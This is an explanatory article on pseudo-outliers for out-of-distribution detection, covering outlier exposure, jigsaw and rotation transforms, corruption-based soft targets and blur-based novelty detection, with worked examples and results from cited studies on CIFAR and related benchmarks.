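# Pseudo-outliers made by transforming or mixing training images

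## What is a pseudo-outlier, and why make one from the training data?

A pseudo-outlier is an altered or blended training image that stands in for the unfamiliar pictures an image classifier may receive after training. Researchers make them by rotating photographs, shuffling their pieces, adding noise or blur, or mixing two photographs into one. The purpose is to build a classifier that abstains when a picture belongs to none of its classes, without first collecting such pictures.

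A classifier trained in the ordinary way cannot abstain. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour photographs, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A network trained on it computes ten numbers, called logits, for any image. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. An image that belongs to none of the ten classes is processed in the same way, and one class often receives nearly all of the probability. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) report a CIFAR-10 network that assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photographed house number from SVHN, a collection of street digits. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random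 pixels to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its predicted class had an average probability of 91%.

### Detection by a score and a threshold

Images from the same source and classes as the training images are in-distribution (ID). Anything from outside that source is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the OOD images of most interest here show classes that were absent from the network's training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of shift in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. A semantic shift changes what the image shows, while a covariate shift changes how it looks but not its class, as in a blurry photograph of a dog, which a good system should still label as a dog. The distinction matters for pseudo-outliers because most transformations directly change how an image looks but only sometimes change what it shows.

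A detector computes a familiarity score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The classifier labels images that score above the threshold and abstains on the rest, which can go to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind a diagnostic model that passes difficult cases to a human. They used the simplest score available, the maximum softmax probability. It is a poor measure of confidence by itself, as the 91% on noise shows, but it tends to be lower on OOD images than on ID ones, which is enough for thresholding. Another choice is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ f_k log f_k, where f_k is the probability of class k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and log 10, about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally, so high entropy signals unfamiliarity.

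Liu and colleagues proposed the energy, −log Σ exp(logit_k), which is lower for familiar images. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Suppose one logit is 10 and the other nine are 0, so the top probability is 0.9996. Subtracting 5 from all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy from about −10 to about −5. The house number and the CIFAR-10 image above had almost equal top probabilities, but their energies were −7.11 and −11.19.

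Two figures usually summarise how well a familiarity score works. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, and lower is better. For example, suppose one ID image scores 0.40, three score 0.70 and sixteen score 0.95, while four OOD images score 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The ID image scores higher in 20 + 19 + 19 + 16 = 74 of the 80 possible pairs, so AUROC is 92.5%. A threshold of 0.70 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images and one of the four OOD images, so FPR95 is 25% even though AUROC is above 90%.

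Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, define FPR95 differently. They treat the OOD images as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the toy test that would be 20%, because catching all four foreign images means rejecting four of the twenty familiar ones. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer for comparing papers.

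The difficulty of a test depends heavily on its OOD images. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD images differ from the training images only in meaning, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the later version counts CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. It is hard to separate near from far by meaning with ImageNet's thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, which makes the near-OOD sets harder by construction. Elsewhere, near-OOD images can be easier. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, *RankOOD* (2025) lists an AUROC for the maximum softmax probability of 80.27% on near-OOD images and 77.76% on far-OOD ones.

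### Outlier exposure and its best possible answer

All these scores can be read off an ordinary classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, changed the training itself. Their method adds a set of outlier images to the training data and penalises the network for preferring any class on them. For a classifier f with K classes, the loss is

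average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + w · average over outliers of CE(f(x), uniform)

Here CE is the cross-entropy. On an ID image with label y it equals −log f_y, which pushes the probability of the correct class towards one. On an outlier it equals −(1/K) Σ log f_k, which is smallest when every class has probability 1/K. The weight w balances the two terms, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images. The method raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, averaged over OOD test sets not used in training, from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100.

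What would a perfectly trained network output under this loss? Take a single point x in the space of images. Let p be the density of ID images there, q the density of outliers, and P(k|x) the probability that an ID image at x has label k. The contribution of x to the loss is

−Σ_k [p·P(k|x) + w·q/K] · log f_k

The f_k must add up to one. Minimising under that constraint (with a Lagrange multiplier) makes each f_k proportional to its bracket, and the brackets add up to p + w·q. Hence

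f_k = [p·P(k|x) + w·q/K] / (p + w·q)

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result in a form that is easier to picture. The weighted probability that x came from the ID images is r = p/(p + w·q). The best output is r·P(k|x) + (1 − r)/K, a blend of the ordinary classifier's answer and a uniform guess over the K classes. With ten classes, w = 0.5 and an ID label that is certain, the formula gives the following results.

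| Densities at x | Probability of the labelled class | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (only ID images) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| q = p (equal densities) | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| q = 10p (mostly outliers) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| p = 0 (only outliers) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| p = q = 0 (neither) | undetermined | undetermined |

The second row describes a pseudo-outlier that still looks like an ordinary training image. Such pseudo-outliers lower confidence from 1.00 to 0.70 on pictures the classifier should recognise. The uniform term adds the same amount to every class, so it never changes which class ranks first. In theory, this overlap with the training images therefore lowers confidence but not accuracy. A real network with finite data and capacity may lose some of both.

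The score is also ambiguous. At q = 2p the labelled class gets 0.55, but so does the likelier class of a perfectly familiar image whose label is split 55–45 between two classes. For this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues find that r alone, rather than the maximum probability, is the ideal score when the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers. They also note that r reflects only the outliers used in training, so combining r with the classifier's certainty helps when the test outliers are quite different.

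The last row, where neither ID images nor outliers occur, matters most here. The loss doesn't constrain the output there, so the output depends on how the network generalises. New kinds of object will often fall in this region. Using outliers that cover the whole space of possible images, such as uniform noise, does little to solve this. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an optimal discriminator between ID images and uniform noise ranks images exactly as the density p does, and density estimates have a poor record at detecting OOD photographs. Learning to tell photographs of trucks from static teaches a network little about photographs of tractors. Useful outliers have to lie near the OOD images that the network would mistake for ID ones, and nobody knows in advance where those are.

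Classifiers trained with real outliers can also struggle with near-OOD images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection, and measured FPR95, here the percentage of foreign images accepted. It fell from 47.87% to 9.58% on SVHN digits, but only from 60.43% to 54.05% on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swapped roles, FPR95 rose slightly, from 80.55% to 84.64%.

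Researchers are still developing outlier exposure. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new variant, calls the family the most effective approach to OOD detection. It criticizes the uniform target for ignoring how outliers resemble the known classes. A school bus doesn't belong to any class in a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it looks far more like a truck than a cat. *AOE* therefore replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. On CIFAR-100, the gain was again small for near-OOD images, with a reported FPR95 reduction of 0.64%, compared with 9.11% for far-OOD images.

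### The trouble with collecting outliers

*FodFoM* (2024), which generates artificial outlier images with large pretrained models, identifies the cost of collecting real ones as a limit on the whole approach. Much of the early work took its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge set of pictures scraped from the web, but the dataset's creators withdrew it after other researchers pointed out offensive images in it. A scraped collection also tends to contain classes the network is supposed to recognise. Unless someone removes the images of those classes, they are given the uniform target, as in the 0.70 row of the table.

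If the outliers used in training share classes with the OOD images in the test, the test is unfair because the detector has already learned to reject those classes. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first version of their benchmark had this flaw, and they now keep the two sets of classes separate.

Choosing which images to collect is also difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues favoured large, varied sets of real photographs, but Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) argue in *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability* that success must depend on how closely the chosen set resembles the OOD images met in use, which is hard to measure. The problem is sharper in specialised work, since a clinic can hardly photograph diseases it has not yet encountered. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant disease, includes a classifier with an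 extra output trained on labelled OOD images. It describes the classifier's assumption of a known, labelled OOD distribution as operationally demanding.

Altered training images avoid most of these problems. They don't have to be collected, and a few lines of code can produce new ones for every training batch. They also share the originals' camera, lighting, resolution and style. This may be their most valuable property, because if the outliers came from another website, the network could reduce the loss by detecting that site's image compression, without learning anything about the objects in the pictures. Shuffling the pieces of a truck photograph avoids that clue but introduces others, such as the straight seams between the pieces.

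*Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023), a paper on shrinking training sets to a handful of synthetic images, calls the approach pseudo-outlier exposure. It is outlier exposure with corrupted ID images in place of collected outliers. The paper requires the corruption to change the meaning of the image noticeably, because otherwise the image is still an ID sample and the uniform target is a wrong label.

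### Three signals for a transformed image

The methods described so far train the network to reject a transformed image by pushing its class probabilities towards equality. Adding a "none of these" class has a similar effect. Hendrycks and colleagues found the extra class less competitive than the uniform target, but the difference nearly disappeared when Bitterwolf and colleagues later trained both in the same way. Averaged over five set-ups with real outliers, FPR95 was 60.83% for plain classifiers, 19.53% for outlier exposure and between 19.29% and 19.62% for the extra class, depending on the score used. How the network is trained to reject outliers seems to matter much less than whether it is trained on outliers at all.

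Another option is to train the network to predict which transformation was applied. The trainer adds an auxiliary head, a second output layer on the same network, and trains it to predict, for example, whether the image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This task sets no target for the class probabilities, so any benefit must come from the features the two heads share or from a detection score built on the new head.

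The remaining signal acts on the features themselves, the list of numbers z(x) that the network computes for an image before any output layer. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, built on contrastive learning, which pulls two lightly altered copies of one image together in feature space and pushes different images apart. They added shifting transformations, alterations strong enough to move an image visibly away from the training distribution, and treated each shifted copy as though it were a different image. For an image x with a lightly altered copy x⁺, the loss is in essence

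−log [ exp(sim(z(x), z(x⁺))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z(x), z(x′))/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over x⁺ and all the images to be pushed away, the rotated copy of x among them. Suppose τ is 0.5, the light copy has similarity 0.9 to x, and one unrelated image has similarity 0.1. If the rotated copy also sits at 0.9, the loss is 0.79. Move it out to 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.34. Tack and colleagues combined this signal with an auxiliary head that names the transformation, so the two are compatible.

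The signals depend on different assumptions about the altered image. Training a model to reject a shuffled or rotated truck is right only if the image should no longer count as a truck. Training it to name the transformation, or to separate the altered image's features from the original's, requires only that the two images differ detectably, which can be true even when anyone would still recognise the truck.

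## When does shuffling or rotating an image turn it into an outlier?

Ordinary data augmentation adds altered images to a training set that keep their class, such as mirrored or slightly cropped photographs. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) instead altered images so heavily that they could no longer belong to the training distribution, and used them to train a network on what to avoid.

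### Keeping the texture and breaking the arrangement

The method assumes that altered images and real ones never coincide, so in the previous section's notation, p must be zero wherever q is positive. Random noise meets this condition, but Sinha and colleagues wanted outliers that lie close to the training images without being among them. In a toy experiment, a network trained on pictures of six dots produced pictures with anywhere from two to eight. When they added pictures of four, five and seven dots as negative examples, the network produced only pictures with six.

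Most photographs have nothing so easy to count, so Sinha and colleagues used a known weakness of convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time. These networks are good at recognizing local detail such as fur or bark but worse at recognizing how the parts of an object fit together. If an altered image keeps the local detail but breaks the overall layout, a network can only tell it from a real one by using the layout.

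They made such images in several ways. A jigsaw divides the image into a K×K grid of equal patches and rearranges them in a random order other than the original. A 2×2 grid worked best. On a 32×32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, that gives four 16×16-pixel patches and 23 possible wrong arrangements. Stitching joins half of one image to half of another, either side by side or one above the other. Patch replacement picks a rectangle whose height and width are each between a third and a half of the image's. It then fills the rectangle with its own average colour, a variant of the Cutout technique, or with the same region of another image, as in CutMix.

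These changes preserve much of the original picture. The replaced rectangle covers between 11% and 25% of it, so at least three quarters of a truck photograph remains. Of the 23 jigsaws, 14 leave at least one quarter of the picture in place. An object that lies entirely within one quarter stays whole in all 23, which is one reason to shuffle only the pixels that define the class.

Sinha and colleagues tested the altered images in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. They gave the discriminator the altered images as extra fakes. They measured the quality of the generated images with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell from 18.64 to 12.61 with jigsaws and to 13.97 with stitched images. Using Gaussian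 noise as the extra fakes left it almost unchanged, at 18.72.

They also tried each alteration as extra real images instead of fakes, which roughly tests whether it takes an image out of the distribution. Jigsaws treated as real raised the distance to 98.09. Mirrored photographs did no harm as real images (16.65) but raised the distance to 124.32 as fakes, because a mirrored truck is still an ordinary picture of a truck. Random crops don't fit this pattern so well. Used as fakes, they lowered the distance to 15.05, about as much as CutMix did, although a cropped photograph usually keeps both its class and its layout. An alteration can evidently help as a negative example even if the altered image stays close to the real ones.

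Sinha and colleagues used the discriminator's output as a familiarity score for anomaly detection. They trained on CIFAR-10, with and without jigsaws as fakes, and measured AUROC against five other datasets.

| OOD test set | Without jigsaws | With jigsaws |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 70% | 69% |
| SVHN digits | 75% | 61% |
| Places-365 (scenery) | 35% | 58% |
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 40% | 62% |
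| CIFAR-100 | 63% | 64% |
| Average | 57% | 63% |

The gain in the average comes almost entirely from scenery and Tiny ImageNet, where the plain discriminator did worse than chance because it tended to rate those images as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own. On the other three sets, the average fell from 69% to 65%. On near-OOD images from CIFAR-100, the jigsaws added one point. The discriminator had learned to recognise jigsaws very well, but very little of that skill carried over to new kinds of object. Its outputs for an image and its jigsaw were nearly equal before the change and typically differed by about ten logits afterwards.

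A discriminator is also a weak detector to begin with. Even allowing for different test sets, it did far worse than the plain classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues started from, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much jigsaws would help a good classifier.

### Shuffling pixels instead of patches

Shuffling an image in smaller pieces destroys more of its structure. A 32×32 image has 1,984 pairs of pixels that touch along a side. A 2×2 jigsaw keeps 1,920 of these pairs together, or 97%, and a 4×4 jigsaw keeps 90%. Shuffling every pixel separately keeps almost none. If each pixel's three colour values stay together, the shuffled image retains only the original's colour histogram, a count of how many pixels have each colour. Fur, wheels and edges disappear, and the picture looks like coloured static.

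*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes training a classifier to be unsure about noise images. Half of these outliers were training images with their pixels permuted, and the other half were random values. The researchers blurred both kinds to make them smoother, then stretched the contrast back to the full range. These images made up half of every training batch, and the loss penalized the largest class probability the classifier gave them.

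On CIFAR-10, training with these outliers raised AUROC from 82.7% to 100% for new noise of the same kind and from 85.0% to 97.8% for SVHN digits. AUROC fell slightly for CIFAR-100, from 85.6% to 85.0%, and for photographs of classrooms, from 87.2% to 86.4%. The error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.87%, as one would expect when the outliers are far from the training images. That distance is presumably also why the outliers didn't improve detection of unfamiliar objects.

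Training on noise did not make the network reliably unconfident even on noise. After training, its average top probability on noise was 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The researchers then altered the noise images to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average top probability went back up to 0.985, although the altered images still looked nothing like CIFAR-10 images. Training on noise altered in the same way prevented this, but AUROC for CIFAR-100 still only reached 85.2%.

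### Pseudo-outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues had used images cut into sixteen shuffled patches, speckled images and images with inverted colours as validation outliers, to stand in for the unfamiliar images of the final test. Pseudo-outlier exposure, the method in *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation*, uses similar images during training.

Each training image receives one of four corruptions. Jigsaw shuffles six to eight patches. Invert replaces every value v in some of the colour channels with 1 − v. Mosaic blurs the image until it is unrecognisable. Speckle multiplies each value by a random factor between one and two and caps the result at 1.

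A corruption must change the meaning of the image, but the same alteration can change the meaning of one class and not another. Mirroring a handwritten 2 makes it an invalid digit, for example, but leaves an 8 as an 8. For digits, the researchers therefore allowed flips as corruptions but excluded 0, 1 and 8 from horizontal flips and 0, 1, 3 and 8 from vertical ones. Half-turns would have needed even more care, since an upside-down 6 is a 9, and the uniform target would penalise the model for correctly recognising it.

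Most of the experiments used distilled training sets. For CIFAR-10, distillation compressed 50,000 photographs into 100 synthetic images, ten per class, alongside 100 synthetic outliers. Small networks trained on such sets classify only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the following figures come from very weak classifiers. The upper rows compare collected images and noise as outliers, and the lower rows compare the four corruptions. The baselines without outliers differed slightly (63.36% and 64.06%), so the gains are easier to compare than the raw scores.

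| Outliers used in training | AUROC | Gain over no outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 66.81% | +3.45 |
| Uniform noise | 66.71% | +3.35 |
| SVHN digits | 66.33% | +2.97 |
| 300,000 random images | 70.12% | +6.76 |
| Mosaic | 64.74% | +0.68 |
| Invert | 66.48% | +2.42 |
| Jigsaw | 69.33% | +5.27 |
| Speckle | 70.67% | +6.61 |
| All four corruptions | 72.50% | +8.44 |

Plain noise gave about half the benefit of 300,000 random images, and photographs of house numbers did no better than noise. Real images are apparently of little use as outliers if they are all of one kind. The jigsaw came fairly close to the random images, and the four corruptions together did better.

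The lower rows don't fit the rule about meaning well, however. Speckle, which brightens each pixel by a random factor of up to two, was the most useful single corruption, even though a truck altered this way should usually still be recognisable. Mosaic, which hides the object completely, was nearly useless. Closeness to the training images seems to have mattered more here than loss of meaning. The average for the corruptions excludes the test sets of pure noise, so speckle's advantage isn't simply that it trains a network to detect noise.

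The corruptions worked much better than the random images when the test images were noise. With a distilled CIFAR-100 set, AUROC on Gaussian noise was 36.77% without outliers, 72.57% with the random images and 99.56% with the corruptions. On scenery from Places-365, the corruptions did slightly worse than the random images, at 63.18% against 63.94%.

The researchers also trained networks on complete training sets. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 79.95% to 92.25% with the corruptions and to 93.21% with the random images. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 66.71% to 82.09% with the corruptions and to 77.77% with the random images. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases, from 85.72% to 87.10% on CIFAR-10. These results are better evidence than those from the distilled sets, though the networks were still small, with three convolutional layers. None of the CIFAR-10 tests used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set,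 the comparison on which jigsaws and pixel noise had helped so little.

### When the altered image keeps its class

A photograph of a ball is still a photograph of a ball after a quarter turn. In *ReSmooth*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) extend this point to jigsaws and to rotations in general. They agree that such images lie far outside the training distribution, because a network trained on ordinary photographs does badly on them. But they hold that a person would still give most of them the same label. They therefore use jigsaws and images rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as extra training examples, with a softened version of the original label:

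target = (1 − α) · original label + α · uniform

Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary training target, and α = 1 gives the target used in outlier exposure. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked well in most of the experiments. With ten classes and α = 0.3, the target for a rotated truck is 0.73 for truck and 0.03 for each of the other classes.

On CIFAR-100, a mid-sized network called ResNet-18 reached 78.01% accuracy with ordinary training. Adding jigsaws gave 78.00% with full labels and 79.56% with softened labels, while adding rotated images gave 76.67% and 78.23% respectively. A larger network gained from both kinds of image even with full labels, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller one lacks the capacity to represent two distributions at once. The benefit of labelling a jigsaw of a truck as a truck would be hard to explain if it were no longer a truck.

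Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, give another reason to doubt that shuffling removes the class. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained one only on ImageNet photographs whose patches they had shuffled. It classified 79.1% of ordinary test photographs correctly, about five points fewer than a network trained in the usual way. The shuffled images were mostly unrecognisable to people, but they kept enough detail for the network to learn most of the thousand classes. That detail was less reliable for drawings and other artistic renderings of the same classes, on which accuracy fell by 17 points.

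Qin and colleagues took this as an argument for rejection. They rotated each patch separately, gave the resulting images the uniform target, and trained a new transformer with them. Its accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2% on ordinary photographs, and from 50.8% to 52.4% on noisy, blurred and otherwise degraded ones. Accuracy has therefore improved both with the label kept and with it removed, in separate experiments. Neither group tested how well its networks detect unknown classes, and small accuracy gains on known classes don't show which treatment is better for that.

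### What rejection costs

Under outlier exposure, the best possible output moves closer to a uniform guess as q, the density of outliers, grows relative to p, the density of training images. Whether a shuffled or rotated image counts as an outlier therefore depends on whether it could also have appeared as an ordinary image.

Suppose one of ten classes is gravel, photographed from straight above. A quarter turn produces another ordinary photograph of gravel. If all the outliers are rotated images, q therefore equals p for gravel photographs, and with w still at 0.5, the probability of gravel drops to 0.70. This equals the softened target of *ReSmooth* with α = 1/3, except that the network now has to output it for the original photographs too.

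Gravel still ranks first, but including it makes the detector worse for the other nine classes because all ten share one threshold. If a tenth of the ID images are gravel and the other nine classes still score 1.00, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images has to drop to 0.70. The detector would previously have rejected an unfamiliar animal that scores 0.80 because it resembles a cat, but now accepts it.

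Mixing corruptions reduces the damage. If rotations make up a quarter of the outliers and the other three quarters never look like ordinary gravel, q is p/4 and the probability of gravel is 0.90. This may partly explain why the four corruptions together did better than any one of them alone, although nobody tested that explanation.

The calculation gives a different result for trucks. If every truck in the training set stands on its wheels, an upside-down truck has p = 0, and the network can give it 0.10 for every class without losing any confidence on upright trucks. The same is true of a jigsaw of gravel, because its seams distinguish it from any real photograph. Both images are outside the training distribution, but they still show a truck and gravel. The network can learn to reject them without doing worse on the training data. It could also learn to keep their labels, as Wang and colleagues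 do, with no more effect on the training data.

The formula also assumes that the network can tell the two kinds of image apart. If its features are the same for a truck and a shuffled truck, as they would be in a network that responds only to local texture, the loss pulls both towards the same compromise of 0.70. The network can improve on that only by learning something that the shuffle changes. Ideally it would learn how a truck's parts fit together, which might also help with an unfamiliar vehicle, but it could just as easily learn to detect the seams between the shuffled pieces.

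Whether a classifier should reject the upside-down truck depends on where it will be used. If a fixed camera above a motorway records one, there has probably been an accident, and it is sensible to pass the picture to a person even though the object is a truck. A phone held upside down can produce the same image, but then the classifier should answer "truck". In aerial photographs, trucks already point in every direction, so rotated copies look like ordinary training images, and training the classifier to reject them does as much harm as it did for gravel.

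## How badly must an image be corrupted before it should count as unfamiliar?

Fog, blur and noise vary in severity. A truck in light fog is still recognizable, but thick enough fog leaves only a uniform grey image. Anyone who corrupts training images to make outliers has to decide how severe the corruption must be before an image counts as an outlier, or use a training target that changes with severity.

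Researchers usually make such images with the software behind ImageNet-C, a test collection of corrupted photographs. The collection has fifteen standard corruptions, including snow, fog, contrast changes, JPEG compression, and several kinds of noise and blur. Each comes at five severities, which gives 75 transformations. Severity 5, the worst, can hide the object completely, so *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal image features, leaves it out.

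### Keeping every label or rejecting every image

Techapanurak and colleagues compared the two simplest policies on CIFAR-100, using Wide ResNet 40-4, a 40-layer convolutional network. They trained one copy on clean photographs only and a second on corrupted photographs with their original labels, choosing the type and severity of corruption at random. They trained a third on equal numbers of clean and corrupted photographs, with the uniform target for the corrupted ones, as in outlier exposure.

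Both uses of corrupted images improved OOD detection but made the network worse at classifying clean images. Rejecting the corrupted images lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 76.6%. Techapanurak and colleagues concluded that each policy is wrong about some of the images. Keeping every label trains the network to classify objects that are no longer visible, while rejecting every image trains it to reject some that are still easy to recognize. The drop in accuracy is consistent with that explanation, but the network may instead lack capacity, as Wang and colleagues suggested of their ResNet-18.

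They also tried adversarial examples as outliers, using photographs with small pixel changes computed to mislead a classifier. The network trained on these detected OOD images less well than the one trained to reject corrupted photographs. An adversarial photograph of a truck usually still looks like an ordinary truck, so this may be another case of the uniform target contradicting a visible object.

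### Accuracy as the target

Their remedy is to measure how much damage each transformation does. They first train a classifier on clean images. Then they apply one of the 75 transformations to the whole training set and record the share of images, a, that the classifier still gets right. Every image altered in that way receives the same soft target:

- a for the true class
- (1 − a)/(K − 1) for each of the other K − 1 classes

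With ten classes and a = 0.46, the true class gets 0.46 and each of the others gets 0.06. If accuracy falls to chance (0.10), the target is uniform. A transformation that does not lower accuracy leaves the target close to the ordinary label. The targets have the same form as the softened labels of *ReSmooth*, where a = 0.46 corresponds to α = 0.6, but here the amount of softening depends on measured accuracy and differs between transformations.

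Soft targets do less harm than the uniform target where corrupted and ordinary images overlap, as when a slightly brightened photograph could pass for one taken on a sunny day. At equal densities and with w = 0.5, the uniform target lowers the best possible confidence to 0.70. If the target for the true class is 0.90, confidence falls only to (1 + 0.5 × 0.90)/1.5, or about 0.97.

The measurement is crude in one respect, because a is an average over the whole training set. An accuracy of 0.50 could mean that every image is half legible, or that fog has hidden all the distant birds and left all the close-up frogs untouched. In the second case, 0.50 is too high for the birds and too low for the frogs. The value also depends on the network. A network already trained on noisy photographs would classify more of them correctly and so produce higher targets for the same images. Therefore, a measures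 how unfamiliar a corruption is to a particular network, which may not match how much of the object a person can still see.

Choosing among the 75 transformations at random could give very uneven targets, since many may do about the same amount of damage. Techapanurak and colleagues therefore choose the target first. They corrupt each training image with probability 0.2. To corrupt an image, they draw a number uniformly between 1/K and 1 and apply the transformation whose a is closest to it.

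Suppose there are ten classes and only four transformations, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.20. Choosing at random would apply the most damaging transformation, the one with accuracy 0.20, to a quarter of the corrupted images. Under the sampling rule, it is the closest match for every number from 0.10 to 0.50, so it is used 44% of the time, while the 0.85 transformation is used only 6% of the time. The targets can still take only four values, which is one reason to have many transformations.

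They then train a new network from scratch on the clean and corrupted images and use entropy as the detection score. The 0.46 target has an entropy of 1.88, compared with 2.30 for the uniform target, so the network is trained to give half-legible images an intermediate score.

### Large gains, except on the nearest images

Techapanurak and colleagues tested the method with four training sets, including Food-101, which contains photographs of 101 dishes. The table gives FPR95 for the Wide ResNet, averaged over eight OOD test sets. The last column shows results for outlier exposure with 80 Million Tiny Images.

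| Training set | Ordinary training | Soft targets | Collected outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.22% | 7.95% | 4.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.81% | 13.96% | 57.18% |
| SVHN digits | 26.65% | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Food-101 | 88.23% | 14.56% | 19.98% |

The drop in accuracy almost disappeared. On CIFAR-100, the new network classified 79.21% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 79.28% after ordinary training. The share of training images that were corrupted had also changed, from half to a fifth, but results varied little for any share up to about half, so the soft targets probably explain most of the improvement. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, also fell, from 10.68 to 4.76 percentage points.

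The network trained on CIFAR-100 got worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar, which the averages don't show. FPR95 rose from 77.58% to 85.63%, and AUROC fell from 78.82% to 72.16%. When the two datasets were swapped, FPR95 improved from 57.15% to 51.69%, but AUROC still fell by a point. With collected outliers, FPR95 in the swapped test was 21.52%.

Meanwhile, the CIFAR-100 network's FPR95 on shrunken photographs from Tiny ImageNet fell from 76.59% to 1.65%. The method may be responding largely to how these test images were prepared. Shrinking an image alters its fine detail, and a network trained on blurred, pixelated and compressed images has probably learned to detect such changes. The content of the photographs is a less likely explanation, because they show everyday objects and animals, as CIFAR-10 does, yet are much easier to reject.

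Some corruptions were far more useful than others. Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the experiment using CIFAR-100 as the training set and a selection of the fifteen corruption types.

| Corruptions used in training | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.81% |
| Impulse noise | 74.13% |
| Contrast | 73.25% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.80% |
| JPEG compression | 37.02% |
| Elastic transform | 22.12% |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 40.30% |
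| Elastic transform, pixelation and JPEG | 41.56% |
| All fifteen | 13.96% |

Elastic transform, which warps an image like a stretched rubber sheet, did nearly as well alone as all fifteen corruption types together. Adding pixelation and JPEG compression to it nearly doubled FPR95. Using more types usually helped, but which types were used mattered at least as much as how many. The accuracy measurements don't explain why warping worked so much better than noise, so using all fifteen is safer than guessing which ones will work.

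### Blurred images that look too familiar

Some detectors need blurred images because they often rate a blurred photograph as more familiar than the original. In *Novelty Detection Via Blurring*, Choi and Chung (2019) found this problem in detectors trained without class labels.

One of these detectors, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights. The second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on the training images, and its remaining error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The error should be large on new kinds of image, because the second network wasn't trained on them. But on CIFAR-10 it was about 8% smaller for blurred images than for the originals. It was also smaller for most SVHN digits, with an AUROC of 21.1%, far below chance. The first network's outputs are apparently easy to reproduce on smooth, simple images, whether or not the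 second network was trained on them.

Choi and Chung blurred the training images with singular value decomposition. The decomposition writes each colour channel of a 32×32 image, which is a grid of numbers, as a sum of up to 32 simple patterns, ordered by strength. Removing the weakest patterns removes fine detail. They then added another fixed random network and trained the learning network to imitate one fixed network on sharp images and the other on blurred ones. At test time, they measured only the error against the network for sharp images, so an image that the detector treated as blurred got a large error.

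With CIFAR-10 as the training set, FPR95 fell from 99.2% to 3.1% on SVHN, from 23.8% to 4.4% on the LSUN scene collection, and from 26.4% to 4.8% on Tiny ImageNet. The blur had to be strong. With only 5, 10 or 15 of the 32 patterns removed, the detector couldn't tell the blurred images from the originals, and the method failed. The best settings removed far more, in some cases 28.

They chose the strength using a thousand images from each OOD test set, which a real user wouldn't have. But a version with four blur levels, spaced evenly by how much structure they left in the image, did almost as well without any OOD images. Its FPR95 was 5.9%, 4.6% and 4.1% on the three test sets.

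The kind of alteration mattered as well as the strength. Ordinary Gaussian blur still gave an FPR95 of 52.6% on SVHN. Rotated images raised FPR95 on LSUN from 23.8% to 75.4%, making the detector worse. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the same rotations lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images from 76.9% to 6.3%, perhaps because portraits are consistently upright.

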